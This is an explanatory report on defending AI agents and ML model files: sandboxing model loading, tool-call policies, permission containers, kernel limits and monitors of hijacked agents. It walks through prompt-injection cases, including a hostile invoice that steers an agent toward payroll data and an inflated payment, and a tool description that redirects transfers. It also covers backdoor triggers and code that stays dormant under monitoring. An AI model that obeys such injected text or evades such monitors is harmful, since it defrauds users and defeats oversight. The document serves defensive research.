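For the second test, the researchers collected 88,789 public PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face repositories last updated in 2025. They excluded about 12% because the files needed software libraries that the test environment lacked. A model with missing libraries can crash before it does anything harmful, so counting it as clean would have been misleading. Of the remaining 77,974 files, MOAT flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed that all 23 were malicious.

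MOAT has boundaries for inference, but this test on public models covered only loading, which is a significant gap. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, built a similar system, ModelShield, that monitors both loading and inference. Of the 41 malicious models they found on Hugging Face, 22 acted during loading and 19 only when the model ran. The MOAT researchers also inspected only the files that MOAT flagged, so their test does not show how many malicious files it missed.

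### What zero false positives allows one to infer

Finding no false positives does not mean that the true false-positive rate is zero. If MOAT wrongly flags a benign file with probability *p*, the chance of no false positives among *n* independent benign files is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on *p* with 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

MOAT did not flag 77,951 files. If they were all benign, the upper limit on its false-positive rate is about 0.004%, or one in 26,000 files. A few missed malicious files among them would barely change this figure.

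A bigger problem is that the files may not be independent, since many files on Hugging Face are near-copies of one another and one repository can contain several versions of the same model. If all the files in a repository behaved alike, the effective sample size would be closer to the study's roughly 40,000 repositories, and the limit would be about one in 13,000. That is still low enough for a company that downloads a few models a year. The limit applies only to loading PyTorch and Keras files similar to those in the sample, not to the files the researchers excluded.

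### Why the miss rate depends on the labels

For the third test, the researchers compared MOAT with other tools on 334 labelled pickle models. The dataset came from Kellas and colleagues, who also built PickleBall. PickleBall reads a library's source code to work out which functions its models need, then blocks all others during loading. ModelScan uses a list of dangerous functions and operators, while Fickling checks pickle files against a list of trusted libraries.

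ModelTracer is closest to MOAT because it also runs the model. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) introduced ModelTracer and applied it to 12,973 models. The tool records function calls and system calls during loading, then searches for a few suspicious ones, such as those that open network connections or start programs. MOAT instead lists the actions that are normal.

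The table gives the results under two sets of labels. Under MOAT's labels, 275 models are benign and 59 are malicious, while under the earlier labels, after small corrections, 254 are benign and 80 are malicious.

| Tool | False positives, MOAT's labels | Missed, MOAT's labels | False positives, earlier labels | Missed, earlier labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOAT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21 (26.2%) |
| ModelTracer | 1 (0.4%) | 17 (28.8%) | 1 (0.4%) | 38 (47.5%) |
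| ModelScan | 35 (12.7%) | 5 (8.5%) | 16 (6.3%) | 7 (8.8%) |
| PickleBall | 73 (26.5%) | 0 | 52 (20.5%) | 0 |
| Fickling | 117 (42.5%) | 0 | 96 (37.8%) | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 117 (42.5%) | 0 | 96 (37.8%) | 0 |

The difference in MOAT's miss rate comes entirely from 21 models that the researchers relabelled as benign. Eighteen only print a message or do something similar. Of the other three, one always fails with a syntax error, one prepares malicious code but never runs it, and one tries to run a script that is missing from the dataset. None harms the host, so MOAT records no violation.

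Relabelling also makes some of the other tools look worse. PickleBall blocks all 21 models, which counts as 21 successes under the earlier labels and 21 false positives under MOAT's. PyTorch's developers designed its restricted loader to load weights, not complete models, so many of its "false positives" are refusals of files it was never meant to accept.

MOAT's labels make sense for containment, since a file that only prints a message does nothing to the host that needs containing. But a company deciding whether to trust a publisher would want to know that someone had hidden code in a model, even if the code was harmless. The earlier labels are more useful for that decision, and 26.2% is the relevant miss rate.

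Ali and Case found a similar pattern with ModelShield on the original dataset. It had no false positives among 252 benign models but missed 37 of the 84 labelled malicious. A tool that judges a model by its actions can only detect what happens during the test, and 23 of the missed models ran without doing anything harmful. Most of the others crashed, needed Windows or lacked a required library. ModelShield detected five more after the researchers installed the missing libraries.

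The same paper illustrates an advantage of allowlists. ModelShield looks for 195 attack patterns and generally does not flag reading a sensitive file unless a harmful step follows. In a check of 10,000 public models, it missed one malicious model that read such a file and then did nothing with it. MOAT's loading boundaries would have flagged the read unless the file was in a permitted location.

### Overhead and limits of the implementation

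MOAT is fast enough to check files before deployment. On a laptop without a graphics processor, set-up took between 0.13 and 2.27 seconds on average, depending on the framework and phase, and tracing added between 0.001 and 3.22 seconds. The time that tracing adds to loading grows roughly in proportion to file size, because a larger file needs more read requests. A larger model adds little tracing work during inference, because multiplying matrices requires no system calls.

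As tested, MOAT records violations but does not block them, although its design would allow it to stop the model. It would let the invoice model's hidden shell start, but log it. MOAT therefore belongs in a disposable environment without real invoices or passwords, where a successful attacker would gain nothing.

The researchers do not claim that MOAT resists attackers who adapt to monitoring. Malicious code can check whether it is being observed and stay inactive if so, as other malware is known to do. The researchers know of no public model that does this, but attackers have had little reason to build one while most scanners never run the model. Malicious code can also wait for a particular input or date before acting. A clean result therefore shows only that the file behaved well in that environment on that occasion.

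The company could therefore keep the boundary in force after deployment, so that it still restricts code that was inactive during the test. The mechanism would need low enough overhead to run continuously and, preferably, the ability to block violations.

### Ways to trace and block system calls

MOAT's tracer uses ptrace, a Linux feature made for debuggers. At each system call, Linux pauses the program and switches to the tracer, which can read the arguments, including file paths, and can change or cancel the call. This switching makes ptrace slow for programs that make many calls. The program can also detect that it is being traced.

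With seccomp, the Linux kernel checks each system call against a filter and can refuse it without switching to another program. This is much faster, but the filter has less information because it receives a file path only as a memory address, which it cannot follow. It can therefore stop a program from opening any network connection, but it cannot allow reads from the model's folder while refusing reads from the payroll folder.

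An eBPF program is a small piece of code that Linux verifies and then runs inside the kernel. It adds less overhead than ptrace and can record file paths and network addresses. Whether it can block an action depends on where the operator attaches it. ModelShield attaches its programs to tracepoints, which are suited to observation. An eBPF program can instead refuse actions when attached to the points where Linux security modules, such as AppArmor, make their decisions.

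| Mechanism | Running cost | Can it block? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ptrace | High when a program makes many calls | Yes | Slow, and visible to the monitored program |
| seccomp | Low | Yes | Cannot tell one file path from another |
| eBPF on tracepoints | Low | No, it only observes | Can lose records during bursts of activity |
| eBPF on security-module hooks | Low | Yes | Needs administrator rights and a suitable kernel |
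| AppArmor and similar modules | Low | Yes | Hard to change between loading and inference |

These overheads follow from how the mechanisms work, and neither research team timed the mechanisms side by side. Ali and Case report a median of 12.3 seconds per model for ModelShield, but this includes loading and running the model, so it does not measure eBPF's overhead alone.

For the invoice assistant, combining seccomp, AppArmor and eBPF would work better than using any one of them alone. Loading a PyTorch model doesn't require opening a network connection or starting a new program, so a seccomp filter could block both. AppArmor could restrict file access to the model's folder and the Python installation, and eBPF could record what the process does. A process cannot remove a seccomp filter after installing it, so if the serving process needs a network port, it should open the port before the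 filter takes effect.

### What system calls cannot reveal

All of these mechanisms monitor the interface between a program and the operating system. A backdoored model can do harm without causing unusual activity there. When the trigger appears and the model outputs an attacker's account number, the serving process still receives a request, multiplies matrices and returns text, as it does for every other invoice. Its system calls are normal because the error is in the numbers the model computes.

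*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* excludes such attacks from its threat model, which covers harm to the host, not wrong predictions. Even a perfect boundary around the loader and the serving process would let the false account number through. The next chance to stop it is when the agent program turns the model's text into a tool call.

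## Bounding what an agent does through its tools

If the invoice assistant's model outputs a false account number, a check on the tool call can compare the number with the supplier's record before the payment writer acts on it.

### From text to action

Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. If the invoice assistant used MCP, its work would run as follows:

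1. The agent program asks each tool server for its tools and receives a name and a plain-language description of each one.
2. The agent program sends the model the task and these descriptions.
3. The model outputs a tool call, which is structured text containing a tool's name and arguments, such as a supplier number or an amount.
4. The agent program sends the call to the tool server. The server runs ordinary code, which asks the operating system to open a file or contact another machine.
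5. The server returns a result, and the agent program adds it to the model's input. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or the agent program stops it.

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola et al., 2026) points out that MCP defines the messages but leaves security to the application. Many tool servers run on the user's machine with all the user's permissions. Tool descriptions and results become part of the model's input, so a malicious server can inject instructions through either. It can also start with a harmless description and replace it once people trust the server.

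### Three enforcement points

The company can check a tool call before the tool server receives it, restrict the server while it runs, or restrict every program that the agent starts. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) and *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) check actions at the tool call. Bühler and colleagues run each tool server in a container, an isolated environment that can access only chosen files and network connections. *ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) enforces limits in the Linux kernel.

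| Enforcement point | What it can check | What can go round it | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The tool's name and arguments | Programs that a permitted call starts, and built-in tools that skip the check | About 3 ms per check of a code-running agent (Wang and colleagues) |
| Tool server's container | The server's files, environment variables and network addresses | Actions of the agent program itself, and flaws in the container software | Under 1 ms per operation, plus 89 to 433 ms at start-up (Bühler and colleagues) |
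| Kernel | Files opened, programs started and data sent | Files that nobody listed, and some channels between programs | 12–13% on a virtual machine and 36–62% on a physical one, in file-heavy tests (Cui and colleagues) |

These costs come from the systems' own developers, who measured them on different tasks, so they are not directly comparable.

A check on a tool call cannot control what happens after the call begins. If a permitted call runs a script, the script can start other programs and contact the network without making another tool call. The kernel can intercept those steps, but it cannot read the contents of encrypted traffic.

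### AgentBound's manifests and permissions

AgentBound adapts Android's permission system to tool servers. To build its list of capabilities, Bühler and colleagues matched 16 uses of AI agents from the research literature to the Android permissions each would need. They compared the result with the macOS permission system, dropped permissions specific to phones, such as access to body sensors, and merged similar ones. They then added capabilities that desktop programs need, such as reading environment variables, for a final list of 18.

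| Category | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Files | Read, write, delete |
| System | Read environment variables, set them, run commands, manage processes |
| Network | Make outgoing connections, accept incoming ones, use Bluetooth |
| Peripherals | Use the camera, microphone or speaker, capture the screen |
| Other | Find the location, show notifications, read the clipboard, write to it |

A server's manifest lists the capabilities the server needs and describes its purpose in plain English. Whoever deploys the server then turns each capability into a specific runtime permission. The invoice reader's manifest would list "read files", and the company would grant read-only access to /srv/invoices/incoming/. The payment writer's manifest would list outgoing connections and environment variables, and the company would grant access to the payment system's address and the one variable that holds its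 credential. If the agent requests a runtime permission outside the manifest, AgentBound aborts the run.

As on Android, the manifest alone is too coarse. Among the 296 popular servers studied, 83.1% needed outgoing connections and 74.1% needed to read files, according to automatically generated manifests. At least 57% therefore needed both, and a server with both permissions can read a secret and send it out.

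AgentBound enforces the permissions with Docker, a widely used container system. The container holds only the approved folders and environment variables, and a firewall blocks all traffic except to the approved addresses. The server needs no changes. Bühler and colleagues implemented this fine-grained control for files, environment variables and the network, but a device such as a camera is either fully available or unavailable.

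AgentBound looks up the approved addresses and activates the firewall only after it has downloaded and installed the server's package, so any code the package runs during installation would have open network access. The company could avoid this by installing packages in a separate environment first.

### How accurate the manifests are

Developers may not write manifests, so the researchers built a tool that drafts them from a server's code and documentation. One language model writes five drafts, and a more capable one merges them. The researchers chose the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars from a directory of about 6,000, and could download 296 of them. Generating manifests for these, once with AgentBound's vocabulary and once with Android's, cost $99.25.

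The researchers sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers for review. About 71 developers (74%) did not reply, 17 accepted the manifest, 4 rejected it and 4 were still discussing it. The paper reports an accuracy of 80.9%, which appears to be 17 out of the 21 manifests that were accepted or rejected. If those 21 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be about 60% to 92%. They may not be, since developers who replied could differ from those who didn't.

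In a more detailed test, two of the researchers wrote manifests for 48 servers by hand, judging each server on 17 capabilities. (This is one fewer than the full list, perhaps because they counted writing and deleting files as one.) The tool matched 787 of the 816 judgements (96.4%). This percentage overstates how well the tool did, because most servers need only about three capabilities, so an empty manifest would have matched roughly 80% of the judgements. A more informative result is that the tool's manifest was identical to the handwritten one for 28 of the 48 servers.

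Of the 29 mismatches, 23 were capabilities that the tool left out and 6 were ones it added. A missing capability can stop a server from working, while an unnecessary one lets an attacker do more. The developers who replied reported no missing capabilities, so a developer's quick review may not catch omissions.

### Which attacks the container stopped

Bühler and colleagues wrote a malicious server that tried to steal a private login key. Without AgentBound it succeeded. With only the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it, and with the full restrictions it could not read the key either.

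They then tested 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound stopped eight and blocked parts of a ninth, which combined several attacks. In one case, a map server switched from Google's address to an attacker's while it was running. The container allowed traffic only to Google's address, so the connection failed. Other blocked attacks tried to read files or run commands outside the server's permissions.

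Five got through, including a server for telling the time whose description contained an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to another account. A separate server, which was allowed to make transfers, carried them out. The redirected payment used the same tool and service as a genuine one, with only the recipient changed, so it broke no rule.

Another server was vulnerable to SQL injection, in which hostile text changes the meaning of a database query. The server needed the database for its normal work, so AgentBound had to let the query through. The other three did not involve a forbidden use of system resources.

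These failures show that a permission limits what a component may use but not why it uses it, and the purpose can determine whether an action is harmful. Bühler and colleagues call this the "semantic gap" and acknowledge that access control cannot stop attacks that stay within the policy. The invoice assistant has the same problem because it must contact the payment system to do its job.

### Progent's rules for tool calls

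Progent can narrow this gap because its rules can refer to a call's arguments. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email, which include posting a summary to the user's own account on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Once the agent has found that the account name is alice, the policy includes this rule:

allow send_slack_msg when to = alice

While preparing the summary, the agent reads another email with instructions to forward the inbox to an attacker. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call and returns an error message. The agent can then finish the original task. If an allow rule and a forbid rule both match a call, the forbid rule takes precedence.

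A single fixed policy would be too broad for most tasks, so a language model writes a new one for each. It drafts the first policy from the user's request alone, before the agent has read anything an attacker might control. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes, but by then hostile text may have influenced it. Progent therefore compares each proposed policy *P′* with the current policy *P*. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* allows, the new policy takes effect automatically only when

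A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An SMT solver, a program that checks whether logical formulas can be satisfied, compares the new policy with the old one for every possible combination of arguments. If the new policy allows even one additional call, someone must approve it. About 6% of updates in the researchers' tests needed approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that places hostile instructions in the data agents read during banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both benchmarks, the agent remained about as good at legitimate tasks.

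These low rates show that the language model usually wrote good policies. They do not measure the solver's protection, because the researchers automatically approved every expansion to simulate a careless user. The initial policy alone reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, but the researchers assumed a careful reviewer who would never, for example, approve a policy allowing transfers to arbitrary recipients.

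The researchers also excluded two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. They argue that such attacks could also mislead a person, and that Progent does not claim to stop them. The exclusion is reasonable, but these attacks exploit actions that the agent is permitted to take but that don't serve the user's purpose, so the 1.0% figure provides little evidence of how well Progent handles such actions.

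*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that policy updates depend on a language model to filter out malicious instructions. The objection seems to refer to an earlier version without the solver. It still applies if the company approves policy expansions automatically, because the solver can detect an expansion but cannot determine whether it is legitimate.

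### AgentSpec's rules and responses

An AgentSpec rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. Wang and colleagues give this example for an agent that can transfer money:

trigger Transfer; check !is_to_family_member; enforce user_inspection

The exclamation mark means "not", so the agent must ask the user to confirm before any transfer to someone outside the family. A rule can also stop the agent, run a preset action or tell the model to reconsider. Someone has to write the condition is_to_family_member as a short program, and the rule is only as reliable as that program.

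AgentSpec allows an action if no rule applies to it, whereas Progent works as an allowlist and blocks it. AgentSpec is therefore better suited to adding conditions to permitted actions than to defining which actions are permitted. For example, AgentSpec could require confirmation before the invoice assistant makes the first payment to a supplier, while the company's profile blocks everything outside the permitted actions.

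In the researchers' tests, AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe runs by an agent that writes and executes code. With an agent that plans household tasks for a robot, it prevented every hazardous task, while the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. The researchers wrote the rules for these tests by hand from descriptions of the risks being tested, so the results measure how well AgentSpec stops risks that the rule writer has anticipated.

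OpenAI's o1 model also wrote rules from a tenth of the examples. These rules caught 87.26% of the risky code in the remaining examples. Some were too narrow, such as a rule that protected the system files named in the examples but not similar ones. Others were too broad. When asked to prevent dangerous spills, the model banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a houseplant.

### ContractWarden's limits in the kernel

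AgentSpec can inspect a script before it runs, but it cannot follow every program that the script starts. ContractWarden can apply limits to those programs too, although the limits are much simpler. The company lists the files and folders it wants to protect and gives each one of three settings:

- "Allow" adds no restriction.
- "Deny" prevents access.
- "No egress" lets a program read the data but then prevents the program from sending anything over the network.

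A language model may suggest the settings, but a person must confirm each one before the task begins. ContractWarden keeps the agent's process waiting until the limits are in place, and if the setup fails, the process never starts.

The no-egress restriction has to follow the data. Otherwise, one program could read a protected file and copy it to a temporary file, and a second program could read the copy and send it. ContractWarden therefore records whether each process and file carries the restriction. If *E* is 1 for a restricted item and 0 for an unrestricted one, the updates are

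E(process) ← E(process) ∨ E(file), when the process reads the file

E(file) ← E(file) ∨ E(process), when the process writes to the file

The symbol ∨ means "or", so a restriction can spread but does not disappear when a program reads something harmless. In the example, the first program becomes restricted when it reads the protected file. The restriction then passes to the temporary file and from there to the second program. ContractWarden also tracks several channels through which programs exchange data directly.

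The kernel checks for the restriction when a program opens a network connection and again whenever it sends data. Without the second check, a program could open a connection, then read the protected file and send its contents over that connection.

Cui and colleagues tested ContractWarden against 19 security properties, 30 times each, and all 570 runs passed. They derived these properties from their own threat model, so the tests show that ContractWarden works as designed but do not cover every way an agent might leak data.

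The slowdown was larger on the physical machine than on the virtual one because the physical machine finished the file operations sooner, so the same extra work took up a larger share of the time. The benchmark did little except open, read and close files. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model would probably slow down less, but the researchers have not tested realistic agent tasks.

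The no-egress setting has no exceptions for approved destinations. Like Schneider's rule against sending a message after reading a file, it would stop the assistant from drafting payments once it had read supplier records from a protected file. The restriction can also spread to a file that contains no supplier data, because ContractWarden tracks access to whole files rather than what was copied from them. Cui and colleagues accept these false positives because a program that could remove its own restriction could also leak the data.

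"Deny" is more useful here. The company could apply it to the payroll folder, which the assistant never needs. But someone must remember to list the folder, since ContractWarden doesn't protect files outside its list.

### Narrowing the gap between permission and purpose

More detailed rules at these enforcement points can exclude actions that do not fit the task, although no rule there can establish what the user wanted. The invoice assistant's profile already blocks the redirected payment by requiring the account number to match the supplier's record. Similarly, allowing only digits in a supplier number could reduce the risk of SQL injection, because an attacker could not put a database command in that field.

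Limits on arguments also block some legitimate work. When a supplier changes banks, the assistant cannot pay the new account until someone updates the record. This makes the process for updating records more important, because an attacker who can change the record no longer needs to deceive the assistant.

Rules that depend on earlier actions also have drawbacks. The profile's limit of one draft per invoice stops the assistant from paying an invoice twice, but it also blocks the second payment to a supplier who has agreed to be paid in two instalments. In *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, refused actions do not count towards a budget because they never take effect. A compromised agent could therefore try many variations of a forbidden payment without using up its budget, so the company would need a separate limit on refusals.

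Data-flow rules can depend on where an argument came from. Shi and colleagues describe two systems that do this. CaMeL works out the permitted steps from the user's request, so that untrusted data cannot change them. FIDES labels data by how secret and trustworthy it is, then uses the labels to control what the agent does with it. With such rules, the company could let the assistant take an account number from the supplier database but not from an invoice.

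Such a rule would block the first payment to a new supplier whose bank details appear only on the invoice. The systems also take more work to adopt. According to Shi and colleagues, CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design and makes the agent less useful, and FIDES requires someone to label data sources in advance.

### One hostile invoice at each enforcement point

Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a real supplier's €4,200 invoice. They direct the agent to open a payroll file, look up ten other named suppliers, and pay €9,200 into a new account. The agent follows all of them. When the company's check rejects the new account, the agent retries with the supplier's usual account but keeps the higher amount.

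The table shows what would happen if the company used each enforcement point alone. The limits at the tool call are those in the assistant's profile.

| Requested action | Tool call | Tool server's container | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a payroll file | Refused, because the path is outside the invoice folder | Refused, because the container holds only the invoice folder | Refused, because the company set the payroll folder to "deny" |
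| Look up ten other suppliers | Refused after three lookups | Allowed, because the server may use the database | Allowed |
| Draft €9,200 to the new account | Refused, because the account differs from the supplier's record | Allowed, because the server may use the payment system | Allowed |
| Draft €9,200 to the usual account | Allowed, because the amount is below €10,000 | Allowed | Allowed |

All three enforcement points protect the payroll file if the assistant uses its invoice reader. If the agent program instead used its own built-in function to read files, it would bypass Progent running as a proxy between the agent program and its tool servers. Developers can avoid this by building Progent into the agent program. AgentBound's container would not help, because it surrounds only the tool server. The kernel would still refuse access.

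The draft to the usual account is harder to stop because the invoice is the assistant's only source for the amount. To check the amount, an enforcement point would have to extract the total from the invoice, which is the work the company uses the model for. The accountant can still reject the draft, but only by opening the invoice and noticing that the visible total is €4,200.

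## Detecting and logging deviations

The €9,200 draft to the supplier's usual account passed every enforcement point because no rule tied the amount to the invoice total. Although the profile allows the draft, it could still stand out as unusual if the supplier's last 24 invoices were all between €3,600 and €4,900.

### Rule breaches and unusual patterns

A deviation can be a breach of an explicit rule or an unusual pattern of permitted actions. The enforcement point detects a breach by comparing the action with the profile, as MOAT does with its allowlists. This comparison needs no statistics, because a file is either inside the invoice folder or outside it.

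To detect an unusual pattern, the company needs an estimate of normal behaviour and a limit on how far the component may depart from it. Such detection can reveal misuse that nobody wrote a rule for, but it also produces alerts about rare legitimate work. A detector that flags the €9,200 draft would also flag the same supplier's annual maintenance bill.

### Sequences of actions

Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues introduced a classic method in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996). They recorded the system calls a program made in normal use and stored which calls followed one another within a short window. They then checked later runs for combinations they had not stored.

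A simplified version for the invoice assistant could use windows of three actions. Its normal work looks like this:

open, look up, draft, open, look up, draft

Moving the window along one action at a time gives three different combinations:

- open, look up, draft
- look up, draft, open
- draft, open, look up

Now a hostile invoice makes the assistant look up three suppliers and create no draft, after which it processes an ordinary invoice:

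open, look up, look up, look up, open, look up, draft

This trace has five windows, and the first four are not in the store. The profile permits every action, including three lookups for one invoice, so only the pattern is suspicious. A genuine invoice that names a parent company and its subsidiary would also produce new windows. Adding those windows to the store would prevent the false alert but make some hostile traces look more normal.

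Forrest and colleagues ignored the arguments of each call, so their method would record the inflated draft as "open, look up, draft" and raise no alert. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes a method that extracts recurring units of work from an agent's traces and checks each unit against conditions on its behaviour, so it can detect some errors of meaning as well as errors of order.

### Rates, outputs and repeated tests

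A rate threshold compares how often something happens with its usual frequency. The assistant might average 1.1 supplier lookups per invoice and rarely exceed 1.3 on any day. An average of 2.8 would break no rule but could mean that many invoices contain hidden instructions. The threshold should allow for regular calendar variation, or it will trigger an alert at the end of every month.

The company can also compare the distribution of the assistant's outputs over time. If *p* is the usual share of each outcome *k* and *q* its share this week, one simple measure of the difference is

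D = ½ Σ_k |p_k − q_k|

Suppose 90% of invoices normally lead to a draft, 8% to a request for human review and 2% to no action. This week the shares are 80%, 17% and 3%, so *D* is 0.10. With 1,000 invoices a week, chance alone would usually move the first share by about one percentage point, so a 10-point drop probably means something has changed. But a single fraudulent draft would barely affect *D*.

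The company also cannot tell from the shift alone what caused it. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) proves this for an observer who sees only outputs. A serving program can turn a model's output distribution *P* into almost any other distribution *Q* by adding log(*Q*(*w*)/*P*(*w*)) to the model's score for each output *w*, though it cannot create outputs to which the model gives zero probability. A different model with an unmodified serving program could also produce *Q*. To find the cause, the company would need to compare records of the model file, instructions and settings from before and after the shift.

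Fixed test prompts reduce some of this uncertainty because the inputs stay the same. The company could run the same 50 test invoices every night in a copy of the system with no access to real payments, then compare the supplier, account and amount in each draft with the correct answers. A change in the results would suggest a change in the model, its settings or its tools.

This test detects broad changes well but often misses rare ones. If a fault affects a fraction *f* of invoices, the chance that *n* randomly chosen test invoices include at least one affected invoice is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With *f* = 1% and *n* = 50, this is about 39%. Rerunning the same 50 invoices every night does not improve the chance of finding a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of them.

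### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a large company checks 1,000,000 agent actions a day, of which 10 are hostile. Its detector catches 99% of hostile actions and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, meaning that it wrongly flags one legitimate action in a thousand. On an average day it raises 9.9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Its precision, the share of flagged actions that are in fact hostile, is therefore

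9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

In general, if *π* is the share of actions that are hostile, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of language models, uses an equivalent formula to estimate precision at a chosen rate of malicious behaviour.

Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, credits Stefan Axelsson with applying the base-rate argument to intrusion detection in 2000. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) retells Axelsson's medical example, in which a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test for it has a 1% false-positive rate. Among 10,000 people, the test would wrongly flag about 100 and correctly flag at most one. People tend to notice the 1% and forget how rare the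 disease is. That paper reports the same problem with its own detector of malicious commands, which raised far more false alerts than expected.

A test set with too many attacks or failures can make a detector's precision look higher than it would be in use. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tests a detector for agents that fail at their tasks on a set in which 87% of runs fail, and precision is at least 97%. With a 10% false-positive rate and 63.2% of failures detected, precision would fall to 25% if 5% of runs failed, and to 6% if 1% did.

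Several changes would improve the company's precision, but a higher detection rate is not one of them:

| Change to the example | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Detect every hostile action | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Cut the false-positive rate to 0.01% | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| Cut the false-positive rate to 0.001% | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |
| Check only 20,000 payment actions, which include 8 of the 10 hostile ones | 7.9 | 20 | 28% |
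| Require agreement from a second, independent detector with the same rates | 9.8 | 1 | 91% |

Checking only payments works because hostile actions are more common among them, but it misses the two attacks among other actions. Explicit rules can help catch those attacks, since they add few false alerts when the profile is accurate.

The last row is probably too optimistic, because different detectors can make the same mistakes. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested several trained detectors in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. Three of them wrongly flagged "hard negatives", harmless runs that are hard to tell from attacks, more often than ordinary benign runs. Requiring two such detectors to agree would remove fewer false alerts than the table suggests.

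Precision also matters less when the total number of alerts is small. If the invoice assistant takes 3,000 actions a day, a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces three false alerts a day. With one hostile invoice a year, there are about 1,000 false alerts for each true one. A person can still review three a day. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* recommends choosing the threshold according to how many alerts the team can handle.

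### How well detectors work on agent traces

Most recent detectors judge either a whole run or each action in the context of the run so far. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained classifiers on recorded MCP sessions. A language encoder turned each tool call's arguments and responses into vectors, which the classifiers used to label the session as benign or attacked. A classifier that combines many decision trees gave the best overall ranking of sessions on the main dataset, RAS-Eval, and outperformed neural networks that modelled the links between calls.

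Agent-Sentry, which Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, describe, checks each action before it takes effect. It has three stages:

1. A classifier examines the sequence of actions and the source of each argument, then allows the action, blocks it or marks it as ambiguous.
2. For an ambiguous action, a second check allows sensitive values that are already on a list and come from a trusted source.
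3. A language model compares any remaining action with the user's request. Only 3.1% of decisions reach this stage.

The source of an argument matters because the same value can be right in one task and wrong in another. In one of the researchers' examples, a user wants to email a colleague, while in another an attacker uses the same colleague's address as the target. A fixed list must allow the address in both cases or neither. When the researchers gave Progent one fixed policy per agent, it blocked 97.7% of attacks but allowed only 69.2% of benign runs. This comparison does not cover Progent's ability to write a new policy for each task.

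Other detectors rely mainly on a language model. *StepShield* (2026) compares a language-model judge with a guard that searches for fixed patterns. Abbasi and colleagues tested Meta's AlignmentCheck, a monitor that uses a language model to judge whether the agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. The monitor reads the request and the tool calls but not the tools' results, so text hidden in an invoice cannot reach it directly. For the same reason, it could not detect that the €9,200 draft should have been for €4,200.

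*Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Del Rosario, 2026) trained a language model mostly on examples of attacks and tested it on 30 traces. The table includes this result, but 30 traces are too few for a precise estimate. The last column applies the formula above to each pair of rates.

| Detector and test data | Attacks detected | False positives | Precision if 1% of runs are hostile |
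|---|---|---|---|
| Zavrak's decision trees, RAS-Eval | 92.7% | 7.1% | 12% |
| The same method, ATBench | 64.3% | 27.4% | 2% |
| Agent-Sentry, its own benchmark | 96.8% | 3.6% | 21% |
| Agent-Sentry, tasks from other benchmarks | 90.9% | 35.6% | 3% |
| Language-model judge in *StepShield* | 95.4% | 5.6% | 15% |
| Pattern-based guard in *StepShield* | 86% | 78% | 1% |
| Abbasi and colleagues' sequence network, AgentDrift | 68.2% | 4.5% | 13% |
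| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B, AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 5% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 19% |
| Del Rosario's model, 30 traces | 60% | 66.7% | 1% |

The rows cover different attacks and agents, so they cannot be used to rank the detectors. If 1% of runs were hostile, at least three-quarters of the alerts in every row would be false, and the hostile share is probably far below 1% at a company that processes ordinary invoices. *StepShield* reports a precision of about 60% for its judge, but this assumes that 8.1% of runs go wrong.

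Del Rosario's result is worse than it looks in the table. The model could also label a trace "suspicious", which the study counted as an error. It labelled all 30 traces, including the 15 benign ones, either "suspicious" or "malicious". If both labels triggered an alert, the model would detect every attack but also flag every benign trace.

### Why test results may not carry over

Abbasi and colleagues audited 11 evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none varied that share. Many studies also use AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random attacked run a higher score than a random benign one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC doesn't depend on how rare attacks are, so a detector can score well and still have poor precision. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors scored 0.879 but had a precision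 of 7.6% when 2% of runs were attacks.

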